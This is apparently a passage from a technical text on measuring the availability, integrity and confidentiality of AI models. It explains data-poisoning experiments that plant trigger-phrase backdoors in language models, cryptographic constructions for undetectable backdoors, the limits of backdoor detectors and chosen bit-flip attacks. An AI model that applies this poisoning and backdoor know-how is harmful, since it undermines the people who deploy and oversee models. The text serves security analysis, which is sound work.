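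Despite these disagreements about counting, an outage is a good event to build a measure on. Users notice it, it happens often, and the service works as before once repaired. Its timing can also be recorded precisely. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) reports an outage on 28 April from 17:34 to 18:52 UTC, with the first notice posted by 17:41. People can also agree on how to classify failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into four classes, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. Agreement between the people who classified them was about 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

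### Availability with a quality floor

A service can also fail its users without going down. A provider with more requests than it can handle could pass some to a smaller model, which needs less computing power and makes more mistakes. Every request would still get an answer, so uptime would stay high. The programmer Willison quotes Anthropic in *Anthropic* as saying that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

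Quality has nevertheless dropped for other reasons. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), this was the first of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints, and the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic admitted that neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem at first.

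Anthropic listed the 2025 problem as an incident, *Model output quality* (2025), but the availability formula that Chu and colleagues used counts only outage minutes. Some security specialists define availability in a way that would cover bad answers. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) define it as the guarantee that people can always use services or data as intended. Their example of its loss is a spam filter that still runs but that an attacker has manipulated into blocking legitimate messages. They acknowledge that this stretches the usual meaning, since the attack corrupts the filter's output, which is a matter of integrity.

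One way to include quality is to set a floor and count only the time spent above it. Divide a month into *T* equal intervals. Let *u* be 1 if the service answers in an interval and 0 if it does not, and let *Q* be the service's score on a set of test questions sent to it during the interval. For a quality floor *q*, availability is

$$A_q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\,[Q_t \ge q]$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the score reaches the floor and 0 otherwise. With a floor of zero, this is ordinary availability.

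Suppose a model normally scores 82% and its owner sets the floor at 80%. In a 720-hour month, the service is down for 2 hours and uses a smaller model that scores 71% for 36 busy hours. Its ordinary availability is 99.7%, but its availability is 94.7% if only hours when the model meets the floor count. If each busy hour brings three times as many requests as any other hour, only 86% of requests are answered by a model that meets the floor.

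The result depends on how precisely the owner can measure quality. With 400 fresh questions per test, a score of 82% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A fall to 71% would be obvious, but one test could not reliably distinguish 82% from 80%. Reducing the error to about 0.4 points would take 10,000 questions, 25 times as many. An average can also hide a serious fault that affects only a few users. If the score for 5% of requests drops from 82% to 42%, the overall score falls only to 80% and still meets the floor. Each of the 2026 changes to Claude Code affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the owner would have to test each route through the service separately. Even then, ordinary test questions would not reveal a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

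### Detecting altered files

Stored files are easier to check than a model's answers, because any difference from the original counts as an alteration. A *cryptographic hash* is a short value that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. A developer can calculate the hash when saving the weights, store it elsewhere, and calculate it again before loading them. If the two values differ, the file or the stored hash has changed. At a gigabyte per second, checking the 140-gigabyte model from the first section takes about 140 seconds.

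The chance that an accidental change leaves the hash the same is about 1 in 10^77. The hash is useful for security because there is also no known practical way to change a file deliberately and keep the same hash. Simpler checksums lack this property. CRC-32, which many file formats use, misses a random corruption about once in 4 billion times, which is good enough for errors from a noisy cable. But anyone who alters a file deliberately can always adjust a few other bytes to make the checksum match, so this error rate applies only to accidental corruption.

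The owner of a dataset with millions of files can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes to get one short value for the whole dataset. If that value changes, the owner can use the list to find the altered file and restore only that file from a backup.

A developer who regularly checks file hashes can apply the database model's integrity measure, the share of time in which an item is clean, to stored files. Suppose that accidents corrupt a model's files twice a year, the developer checks the files once a day, and restoring them takes half an hour. Each corruption lasts 12.5 hours on average, so the files are correct 99.71% of the time. With hourly checks, the figure rises to 99.98%. In this invented example, the result depends largely on how often the developer checks the files, which the developer controls. The calculation is valid only if the check results can be trusted. An intruder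 who can replace both a file and its stored hash causes no mismatch, which is one reason to use digital signatures.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the first hash. Berghoff and colleagues recommended cryptography to protect a dataset in transit from a trusted source, but warned that the data may already have been wrong or poisoned before transfer. They noted that as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong because of honest mistakes. A dataset with these errors can still pass every file integrity check.

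The hash test is also stricter than some owners need. Developers often convert weights to another file format or round them to save memory. Either step changes the hash, even if the model's answers stay almost the same. The developer then has to record a new hash for each approved version, and can't use the old one to check whether the conversion went well.

### Silent data corruption

Hashes also don't protect against a chip that calculates the wrong weights. *Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware produces or stores a wrong value without reporting an error. If a faulty GPU corrupts the weights during training and the developer saves and hashes them, the hash will match the corrupted file.

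Wan and colleagues described how an error on one GPU can spread during training. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change, and the cluster combines these results into one update that every machine uses. One wrong result can therefore contaminate the whole model, and it is hard to tell from the combined update which machine produced it. Neural networks also tolerate small errors fairly well, which makes the corruption harder to notice. In one case, the engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines because the error did not recur reliably.

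Operators can express the rate of silent corruption as faulty chips per thousand in use or as wrong results per hour of operation. Either rate requires finding errors that the system does not report. One visible symptom is a *NaN* ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. The ByteDance records include 148 incidents with NaN values in three months. But bad data and programming mistakes also cause NaNs, and many corrupted results are ordinary-looking numbers, so the number of silent corruptions could be higher or lower than this count.

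Diagnostic tests give a better estimate if the operator knows what share of faults they miss. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool had a recall of 70% at ByteDance, meaning it caught about seven out of ten faulty machines. If an operator tested 10,000 machines with such a tool and found 7 faulty ones, the best estimate would be 10 in total, or 1 per 1,000, with 3 still in use. The recall figure is uncertain because it can only be based on faults that someone found by another method, which excludes any type of fault that every available test misses.

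Repeating work is another way to look for corruption. ByteDance developed tests that run a calculation with a known result on one machine, or replay part of a training job on different machines, and compare the results. Suppose an operator repeats a random 1% of all calculations and finds 2 mismatches in a month. That suggests about 200 errors in total, but with only 2 events the true number could easily be half or double that. A more precise estimate requires repeating more work, which takes GPU time away from training.

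These rates are less certain than those for outages, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A faulty chip makes errors regardless of how much harm they will do, so an operator can test a random sample of the work and apply the result to the rest.

### Random and chosen bit flips

Occasionally a bit in a computer's memory changes from 0 to 1 or the reverse, for example when a particle from space strikes the chip. If the memory holds a model's weights, this changes one of them. How much the change matters depends on which bit flipped. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is common in AI, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 7 × 10^36, which can easily make the model's output useless. A random flip in this weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit, but someone who can choose which bit to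 flip can hit it every time.

Many developers store the weights of a finished model as 8-bit integers instead, partly to save memory. A single bit flip can then shift a weight by at most about half of its range, so the worst random flip is much milder. In experiments on image classifiers with 8-bit weights, scattered random flips barely affected accuracy, while a much smaller number of deliberately chosen flips could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

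A model can withstand random bit flips but fail when an attacker chooses the bits, because harmful combinations can be extremely rare. In a hypothetical model with 100 million bits, flipping one particular set of ten would ruin its accuracy. There are about 3 × 10^73 ways to choose ten bits. Even if 10^18 sets were equally harmful, ten random flips would hit one of them only about once in 3 × 10^55 attempts. An engineer could test random flips for a lifetime, never see a harmful case, and correctly conclude that the model withstands accidents. But an attacker needs only one harmful set and has no reason to choose bits at random.

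The same problem affects error-correcting memory, which typically repairs one flipped bit in each small block and detects two. This works against accidents because two independent flips rarely land in the same block. An attacker might concentrate flips in one block, and the low probability of that happening by chance would then be irrelevant.

The average damage from accidental bit flips does not predict deliberate harm. Qi and colleagues identified the worst case as the security specialist's concern. To measure it, a developer could report the smallest number of bit flips known to push the model below its quality floor. This number would be closer to a measure of attacker effort than to a failure rate. It would be only an upper limit on the flips an attacker needs, because a better search might find a smaller set.

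Detection, by contrast, works the same whether a particle or a person flipped the bit. If a server recalculates the hash of the weights in its memory every hour and reloads them whenever the hash is wrong, a flip will last at most an hour. The developer can state that limit without knowing anything about the attacker, provided the attacker cannot also tamper with the check. How many wrong answers the model gives within the hour still depends on which bits changed.

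## Integrity of what a model has learned

Model integrity requires both that nobody has changed the weights since release and that nothing improper shaped them during training. A matching hash is evidence only of the first, since weights poisoned during training also have a valid hash.

Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, drew a similar distinction for ordinary programs. Integrity can mean preserving an invariant, such as the contents of a file, which a hash can check. It can also mean keeping trusted output independent of untrusted input. Independence is an odd requirement for a trained model, because developers use outside data so that it will influence the result.

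### No correct weights to compare with

In *A Framework for Security Metrics Based on Operational System Attributes*, Jonsson and Pirzadeh wrote that measuring correctness requires defining a fully correct state and then measuring how far the actual state deviates from it. They thought this was possible, though not trivial, for data such as database entries. It seemed harder for the system itself, meaning its programs, mechanisms and hardware, and they knew of no research that had attempted it.

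Weights are stored as data but function as a program, one that no programmer wrote. Berghoff and colleagues explained that a developer chooses the training data, an untrained network, a learning algorithm and a target performance, then starts training. If the result falls short, the developer may start again from new random values. Two training runs can therefore produce different weights with similar scores even if nobody has tampered with either, and there is no specification to determine which set of weights is correct.

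Models with exactly the same behaviour can have different weights. In a simple network, swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves every answer the same apart from rounding. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10^2567 ways, so what is in effect the same model can be stored as that many different files, each with its own hash.

An earlier version of the model is an unreliable substitute for the missing reference. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lists the distance from the last best version among possible measures of robustness. But a harmless reordering of the weights can put them far from those of the earlier version, while a few well-chosen bit flips can ruin a model and leave nearly all its weights unchanged. The earlier version may also have been poisoned.

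Honest training is likely to produce some sets of weights and unlikely to produce others. A developer can estimate this distribution for a small model by training it many times, but that is too expensive for a model that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks.

Jonsson and Pirzadeh's more hopeful view of data holds for some training sets. If a photograph of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", a careful person can see that the label is wrong and correct it. There is no comparable standard for judging whether a web page used to train a language model is correct.

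### Share and number of poisoned records

Since the weights have no reference to compare them against, researchers usually measure the attack instead. One obvious measure is the share of the training data that the attacker altered, and Ramirez and colleagues reported that attackers can typically alter less than 30% of it. This percentage may be a poor guide to the damage, because in one case from their survey, a single poisoned example raised the error of a simple handwriting classifier to between 15% and 20%.

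In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per weight at every size, so larger models got far more clean text. At the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

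The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. The final increase in unpredictability was more than four times the level they regarded as a successful attack. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

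A developer might promise that attackers control no more than 0.001% of the training tokens. The table shows how many such documents this limit would allow at 20 training tokens per weight.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
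| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The developer's promise rules out the attack on the smallest model, but for the largest model it allows six times as many documents as the attack needed. The same promise therefore gives much less protection to the larger model, which is probably the more valuable one.

Sampling, which worked well for faulty chips, is also poor at finding a small number of poisoned documents. If the largest model's clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, it would have been trained on about 155 million documents. An inspector who examined 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

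The number of poisoned records is closer to a measure of attacker effort, which Jonsson and Pirzadeh counted among measures of how well a system protects itself. It is incomplete because adding a web page costs much less than bribing a labeller. An attacker may also be able to poison many records through a single public source. Souly and colleagues cited an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that 0.27% would correspond to more than 400,000 poisoned documents.

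The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies between attacks. In experiments on a model with 6.9 billion weights, attackers needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspected that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive steps. They tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more poisoned examples. For the gibberish attack, 250 is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, just as the smallest known number of harmful bit flips is an upper limit on how many flips are needed.

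### Attack success rate

The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and they also reported two other rates. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger for which the model stays in English, and *near-trigger accuracy* is the same share for inputs with a similar but different phrase. An attacker wants a backdoor to score close to 100% on all three.

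These measures work well for a researcher who planted the backdoor. An owner who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which a successful attack leaves intact. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10^15 three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years.

The success rate can also change after the attack. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The amount of clean training that halves the success rate might be a counterpart to mean time to repair, but a single half-life would have been misleading here because the weakening depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They did not test whether backdoors planted this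 way survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they considered earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* to poisoning is the number of poisoned records that provably cannot change a prediction. One way to obtain such a guarantee is by voting. The developer assigns each record to one of many groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the record's contents. A separate model trains on each group, with its random numbers fixed in advance, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one record affects one group, and so at most one vote. If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *r* additions or removals cannot change the outcome as long as

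$$2r < a - b$$

The factor of 2 is there because each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a loan application, with 620 for approval and 380 against. The gap is 240, so adding or removing up to 119 records cannot reverse the decision. Altering a record counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers up to 59 altered records.

This guarantee holds against any attacker, whereas the attack success rate and the poison counts of Souly and colleagues offer no such guarantee. It also doesn't require a correct set of weights for comparison, because it guarantees only that the same procedure would have produced the same answer from slightly different training data. That answer could still be wrong, even with a unanimous vote, if honest labellers made the same mistake in thousands of records.

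The drawback is that each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Even when the vote is unanimous, withstanding 250 added documents requires at least 501 models. The largest model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 501 models, that would leave each with about 519 million, enough at 20 tokens per weight for a model with 26 million weights, 500 times smaller than the original. A bank might accept a somewhat less accurate simple loan classifier in exchange for the guarantee, but a large language model would lose most of its usefulness.

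### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting does not help if the attackers train the models themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own applications, but the company could build in a backdoor and then sell customers advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to guarantee approval.

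One definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with one that also produces a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly and reverse the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models from the two procedures apart, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Because the reference is the whole distribution of honestly trained models, the definition doesn't have to specify which weights are correct.

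Suppose first that the bank can only send the model queries. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the trainer can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The trainer adds a routine that reads part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and sets the model's answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, the bank cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, so it cannot feasibly find an input that reveals the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. The bank might still notice the extra routine if it could inspect the model.

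The proof is much narrower for a bank that can see every weight and all the training data. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer between input and output, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, and adding the pattern to an input reverses the network's answer. In one version, detecting the tampering would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers already rely on being hard. Because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, even a proof that the training run followed the agreed procedure would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered the source of those numbers.

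These theorems do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could meet their stricter standard, because existing statistical tests can detect its traces. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the trainer's own, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no special advantage.

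Later work has extended the proofs to more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues regarded this as far from practical, partly because models without a backdoor would also have to contain scrambled programs. Their own proof applies to deep networks with a random first layer and some restrictions on the rest. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Models with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

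Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing where the pairs are. The harm therefore depends on what the trainer knows, so no measure that uses only the weights can capture it.

### Detectors in practice

A detector's *advantage* is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no detector's advantage on their networks can exceed a small bound, which shrinks as the random first layer compresses its input more.

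No comparable limit is known for ordinary models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original white-box proof relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution. For a large pre-trained model, nobody knows what distribution honest training would produce. This makes it harder both to prove that a backdoor is undetectable and to design a test with a known rate of false alarms.

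Developers therefore have to rely on experiments, in which researchers plant backdoors and count how many a detector finds. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that an attacker who adapts may get past any single published defence. Bogdanov and colleagues mention more recent evidence for this, a 2026 backdoor for image classifiers that withstood several defences applied after training. A detector's score holds for the kinds of backdoor in its test set. The diagnostic tool that caught 70% of ByteDance's faulty machines had a similar limit, but an attacker, unlike a faulty chip, can deliberately choose a kind of backdoor that the detector misses.

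Even a detector with a good score can be of little use when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, which gives it an advantage of 0.8. If one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged models will have one. Lowering the false-alarm rate requires a large set of models known to be clean, and nobody can supply such a set for large language models.

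A model's owner may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the backdoor stops working. The largest change the method protects against is a usable metric, and it holds no matter who trained the model. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who expects the noise can build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

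### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, proposed measuring damage to integrity in bits of information. *Contamination* is how much a user can learn about untrusted inputs from a program's trusted output. It is leakage turned around, with untrusted data reaching trusted outputs instead of secrets reaching public ones. *Suppression* is how much information about the correct output fails to reach the user. If *U* is the untrusted input, *T* the trusted input, *O* the actual output and *S* the correct one, then

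$$\text{contamination} = I(U; O \mid T), \qquad \text{suppression} = H(S \mid O)$$

Here *I* is the number of bits by which seeing *O* reduces uncertainty about *U* for someone who already knows *T*, and *H* is the uncertainty about *S* that remains after seeing *O*.

Suppose a program should pass on one trusted bit, *t*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attacker supplies a random bit, *u*, and noise supplies another, *n*. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

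| Output | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| *t* and *u* side by side | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| *t* XOR *n* | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| *t* XOR *u* | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the top row, the user gets the correct bit along with an unwanted one. In the other two rows, the output alone gives the user no information about *t*. Clarkson and Schneider also separated the attacker's part in the suppression from that of chance by comparing the attacker's most and least damaging choices of input. The difference is 0 bits for *t* XOR *n* and 1 bit for *t* XOR *u*. Availability, measured as a share of time, does not distinguish accidents from attacks.

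For a trained model, *T* could be the records the developer trusts, *U* the records from outside, and *O* the weights. Contamination would then be large for every useful model, because the model is supposed to learn from outside records. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add the 250 poisoned documents. Anyone who knows the trigger can tell the result from the model's behaviour, so the attacker's choice contributes 1 bit of contamination. A harmless encyclopedia article that the model has memorised contributes thousands. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the presence of a backdoor would contribute almost nothing, because the weights hardly reveal it.

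Suppression is also hard to measure without a reference state. Clarkson and Schneider required a specification with exactly one correct output for each input, but honest training has no single correct output. They left specifications that involve chance to future work. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh later proposed a measure for such specifications in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*. It compares a program's distribution of outputs with the specified distribution. This fits training well in principle, but it requires the distribution of honestly trained models, which is unknown for large models.

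Suppression is easier to calculate for a model's answers on a task with known solutions. If half of all loan applications deserve approval and a classifier is right 90% of the time both for those that do and for those that don't, it suppresses 0.47 of the 1 bit in each correct decision. But if an attacker reverses every answer of a perfect classifier, suppression is 0 bits, because a user who knows about the reversal can undo it. A bank that did not know about it would reject every applicant who deserved approval. Chothia and colleagues objected that these definitions require only that the information survives, not that the result is the same.

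Exact calculation is also infeasible for the weights. Chothia and colleagues built a tool that computes these measures for small programs, and it handled up to 2^22 states, about 4 million, in a few hours on a desktop computer. Two 16-bit weights have about a thousand times as many possible combinations. A developer could instead train many small models, add a known set of poisoned records to the training data for half of them, and test how well an observer can tell the two groups apart. This would give an estimated lower limit on the contamination from that one attack, in models small enough to train repeatedly.

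## Why confidentiality is hard to express as a failure rate

Jonsson and Pirzadeh pointed out that a service delivered to a customer is correct, while the same service delivered to an intruder is a failure. They called the ability to deny unauthorised users a service *confidentiality* when the service is information, and *exclusivity* when it is anything else. Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while buying discounted access to the model from an underground seller breaches exclusivity, and the buyer may never learn anything about the weights.

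Under this definition, a disclosure is a failure like any other. Jonsson therefore concluded in *An Integrated Framework for Security and Dependability* that traditional reliability methods, such as Markov models, could produce measures of confidentiality. When Jonsson and Pirzadeh later listed the measures in use, they gave mean times for reliability and safety and the usual ratio for availability, but they had found few proposed measures of confidentiality and none of exclusivity. *Quantifying Risks to Data Assets Using Formal Metrics in Embedded System Design*, by Vasilevskaya and Nadjm-Tehrani, similarly cites Verendel's survey as finding few methods for quantifying confidentiality, integrity or availability.

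Some of this may be neglect, but secrecy also differs from ordinary service in ways that make its failures hard to count.

### Thefts that nobody notices

Customers report an outage because they stop getting answers. When an intruder copies the weights, the service keeps working for customers. It has failed only in letting the intruder copy them, and the intruder has no reason to report that.

In Jonsson's terms, when a system contains a dormant Trojan horse, its protection has failed but its behaviour has not. When weights are stolen, the behaviour has failed too, but the owner may still see no sign of the failure.

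Suppose a developer has guarded a model's weights for five years and has seen no theft. If thefts happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of five years without one is e^(−5λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.6, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6 a year, as long as no theft would have escaped notice. If the developer detects only a share *d* of thefts, then *T* years without a detected theft give the bound

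$$\lambda < \frac{\ln 20}{T\,d} \approx \frac{3}{T\,d}$$

The bound is 1.2 thefts a year if the developer detects half of all thefts, and 6 a year if it detects one in ten. If nobody knows *d*, the fraction of thefts detected, there is no bound.

An upper bound of 0.6 thefts a year still allows a 45% chance of a theft in the next twelve months. Lowering the bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a theft, with perfect detection throughout. Disk manufacturers avoid this problem by testing thousands of disks at once. AI developers could also pool their records, but they would have to trust one another's detection, and records from developers who store weights with the same software are not independent evidence.

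The developer could estimate *d* by staging thefts. If hired testers copied a decoy file ten times and the security team noticed five of the copies, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which would put the bound on real thefts between 0.7 and 3.2 a year. Real thieves may work harder than testers to stay hidden, in which case this range is too optimistic.

Late discovery also weakens the evidence. If the developer learns of a theft only when a copy turns up for sale two years later, five years with no known theft are evidence only about the first three, and the upper bound on the theft rate rises from 0.6 to 1.0 a year.

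### No return to service

The availability formula includes a mean time to repair (MTTR). The owner of a stolen file cannot undo the disclosure, so the MTTR is infinite. The formula then gives zero for every system with any chance of a theft, so a server that loses its secrets once a century gets the same score as one that loses them every week. The semi-Markov estimates of confidentiality avoid this result only by treating the intruder's removal as a repair.

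Some confidentiality failures can be repaired. The owner of a stolen password can change it, which makes the old one worthless, so the time from theft to change is a repair time. Training a new model does not repair a theft of weights in this way, because the thief can keep using the old ones. A leak of a patient's record from a training set cannot be repaired either, because the patient cannot change their medical history.

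Jonsson and Pirzadeh thought it plausible that measuring exclusivity would work in much the same way as measuring confidentiality, but for access to a model, the availability formula seems to fit better. Suppose criminals get into a customer's account ten times a year, and the provider locks them out after 12 hours on average. They have access for 120 hours a year, so the account's exclusivity is 98.6%. This figure is sensible if the criminals only wanted free answers, but if they used the answers to build a copy of the model, locking them out does not undo the harm.

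Reliability engineers measure things that can't be repaired by their probability of surviving until a given date. Jonsson mentioned a model by other researchers that distinguishes a recoverable failure from a system that is "completely down", and a disclosed secret is like the latter. If one server has a theft rate of 0.01 a year and another has a rate of 0.1, their secrets have a 95% and a 61% chance, respectively, of staying confidential for five years. The long-run share of time that the secrets are confidential would be zero for both servers.

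Vasilevskaya and Nadjm-Tehrani built a measure of this kind for embedded devices, such as smart electricity meters. Their *confidentiality loss* is the probability that an attack discloses a piece of data by time *t*, multiplied by what the disclosure would cost a particular stakeholder. They calculate that probability by multiplying the probability that the attack has reached a step that can disclose the data by the probability that the device holds the data when the attack happens. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 4% chance of reaching such a step on a server within a year, the weights are on the server half the time, and their theft would cost $50 million. The confidentiality loss is 0.04 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $1 million.

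Multiplying the two probabilities works for an attacker who breaks in once and leaves. An attacker who can wait on the server until the weights arrive has a 4% chance of getting them, not 2%, which doubles the loss. Vasilevskaya and Nadjm-Tehrani also kept the cost constant over time for simplicity, though they acknowledged it could change. For model weights, the cost probably falls over time, because a model loses value as better ones appear.

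### Extra copies

Engineers add copies to keep a service running. Suppose a developer stores three copies of the weights in separate places. Each copy is unavailable 1% of the time, thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each one within a year, and all these events are independent. All three copies are unavailable at once only one-millionth of the time. But a thief needs only one copy, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%.

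| Copies | Share of time with no copy available | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 2.97% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 9.56% |

Each copy of the weights or training data improves availability by serving as a spare, but secrecy fails if any one copy leaks, much as Patterson's storage system counts as failed when any one disk or fan fails.

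Shared weaknesses reduce availability but also reduce the chance of theft, compared with independent ones. If one event makes all three copies unavailable, the developer has no usable copy 1% of the time. If one flaw exposes all three copies to theft, the chance of a theft stays at 1% instead of rising to 2.97%. Storing each copy with different software helps avoid a common failure, but it also gives thieves three sets of flaws to search.

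Jonsson cited an earlier warning that mechanisms for tolerating faults can undermine security, along with a possible solution called *fragmentation-redundancy-scattering*. The system cuts a file into fragments, copies them and spreads them over several machines, so an intruder on one machine gets only part of the file.

*Secret sharing* is a mathematical version of the same idea. It can turn a file into three pieces so that any two can rebuild it and one alone gives no information about its contents. With the 1% figures from above, the owner cannot rebuild the file 0.03% of the time, and a thief has a 0.03% chance of collecting two pieces within a year. Both figures are more than 30 times lower than for a single copy.

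Over longer periods, secrecy does worse than availability, because two outages stop the owner only if they overlap, while a thief can take one piece this year and another four years later. The chance of two pieces being stolen within five years is 0.7%, which is 23 times the one-year figure but well below the 4.9% for a single copy. The owner can prevent stolen pieces from accumulating by regularly making new pieces and destroying the old ones.

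For model weights, secret sharing helps mainly with backups, because the servers that answer queries normally need the weights in usable form. If a provider runs 100 such servers and thieves have an independent 1% chance of copying the weights from each one in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 63%.

### What a single run cannot show

So far, the secret has been a file that a thief either copies or does not. But people can also infer secrets from what a system lets them see, and then it is unclear what event to count as a failure.

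Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, described a system as the set of all *traces* it could produce, where a trace is the complete sequence of states in one run. Many requirements are *trace properties*, meaning an inspector can judge each run on its own. Access control, which requires every operation to be within the rights of whoever requested it, is an example. An auditor with a complete log could therefore count the unauthorised reads of a weight file, so a failure rate for access control makes sense.

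*Noninterference* requires that the actions of people with access to secrets have no effect on what people without access can observe. Let *T* be the set of a system's traces, high(*t*) the secret inputs in trace *t*, and low(*t*) everything in *t* that a person without access can see or enter. For a system without randomness, the requirement is

$$\text{for every } t \in T \text{ there is a } t' \in T \text{ with } \text{high}(t') = \varnothing \text{ and } \text{low}(t') = \text{low}(t)$$

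Confidentiality requires every run to look to outsiders like some run with no secret inputs. Suppose an outsider asks whether a server is busy and the answer is "yes". Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the answer gave anything away. It revealed something about a secret training job if the server was busy only because of that job, but nothing if the server would have been busy anyway.

Whether a run leaks information depends on what other runs are possible, so Clarkson and Schneider classed noninterference as a *hyperproperty*, a requirement on the whole set of traces. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty. They did not claim that all such policies are, because the term "information-flow policy" has no universally accepted definition.

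In one of their examples, a programmer destroys secrecy without introducing any new behaviour. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which of the three it chooses. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The programmer then narrows the choice so that the system always outputs the secret bit. The old version could have produced any run of the new version, but the new version reveals the secret every time. Narrowing a system's behaviour in this way can never break a trace property.

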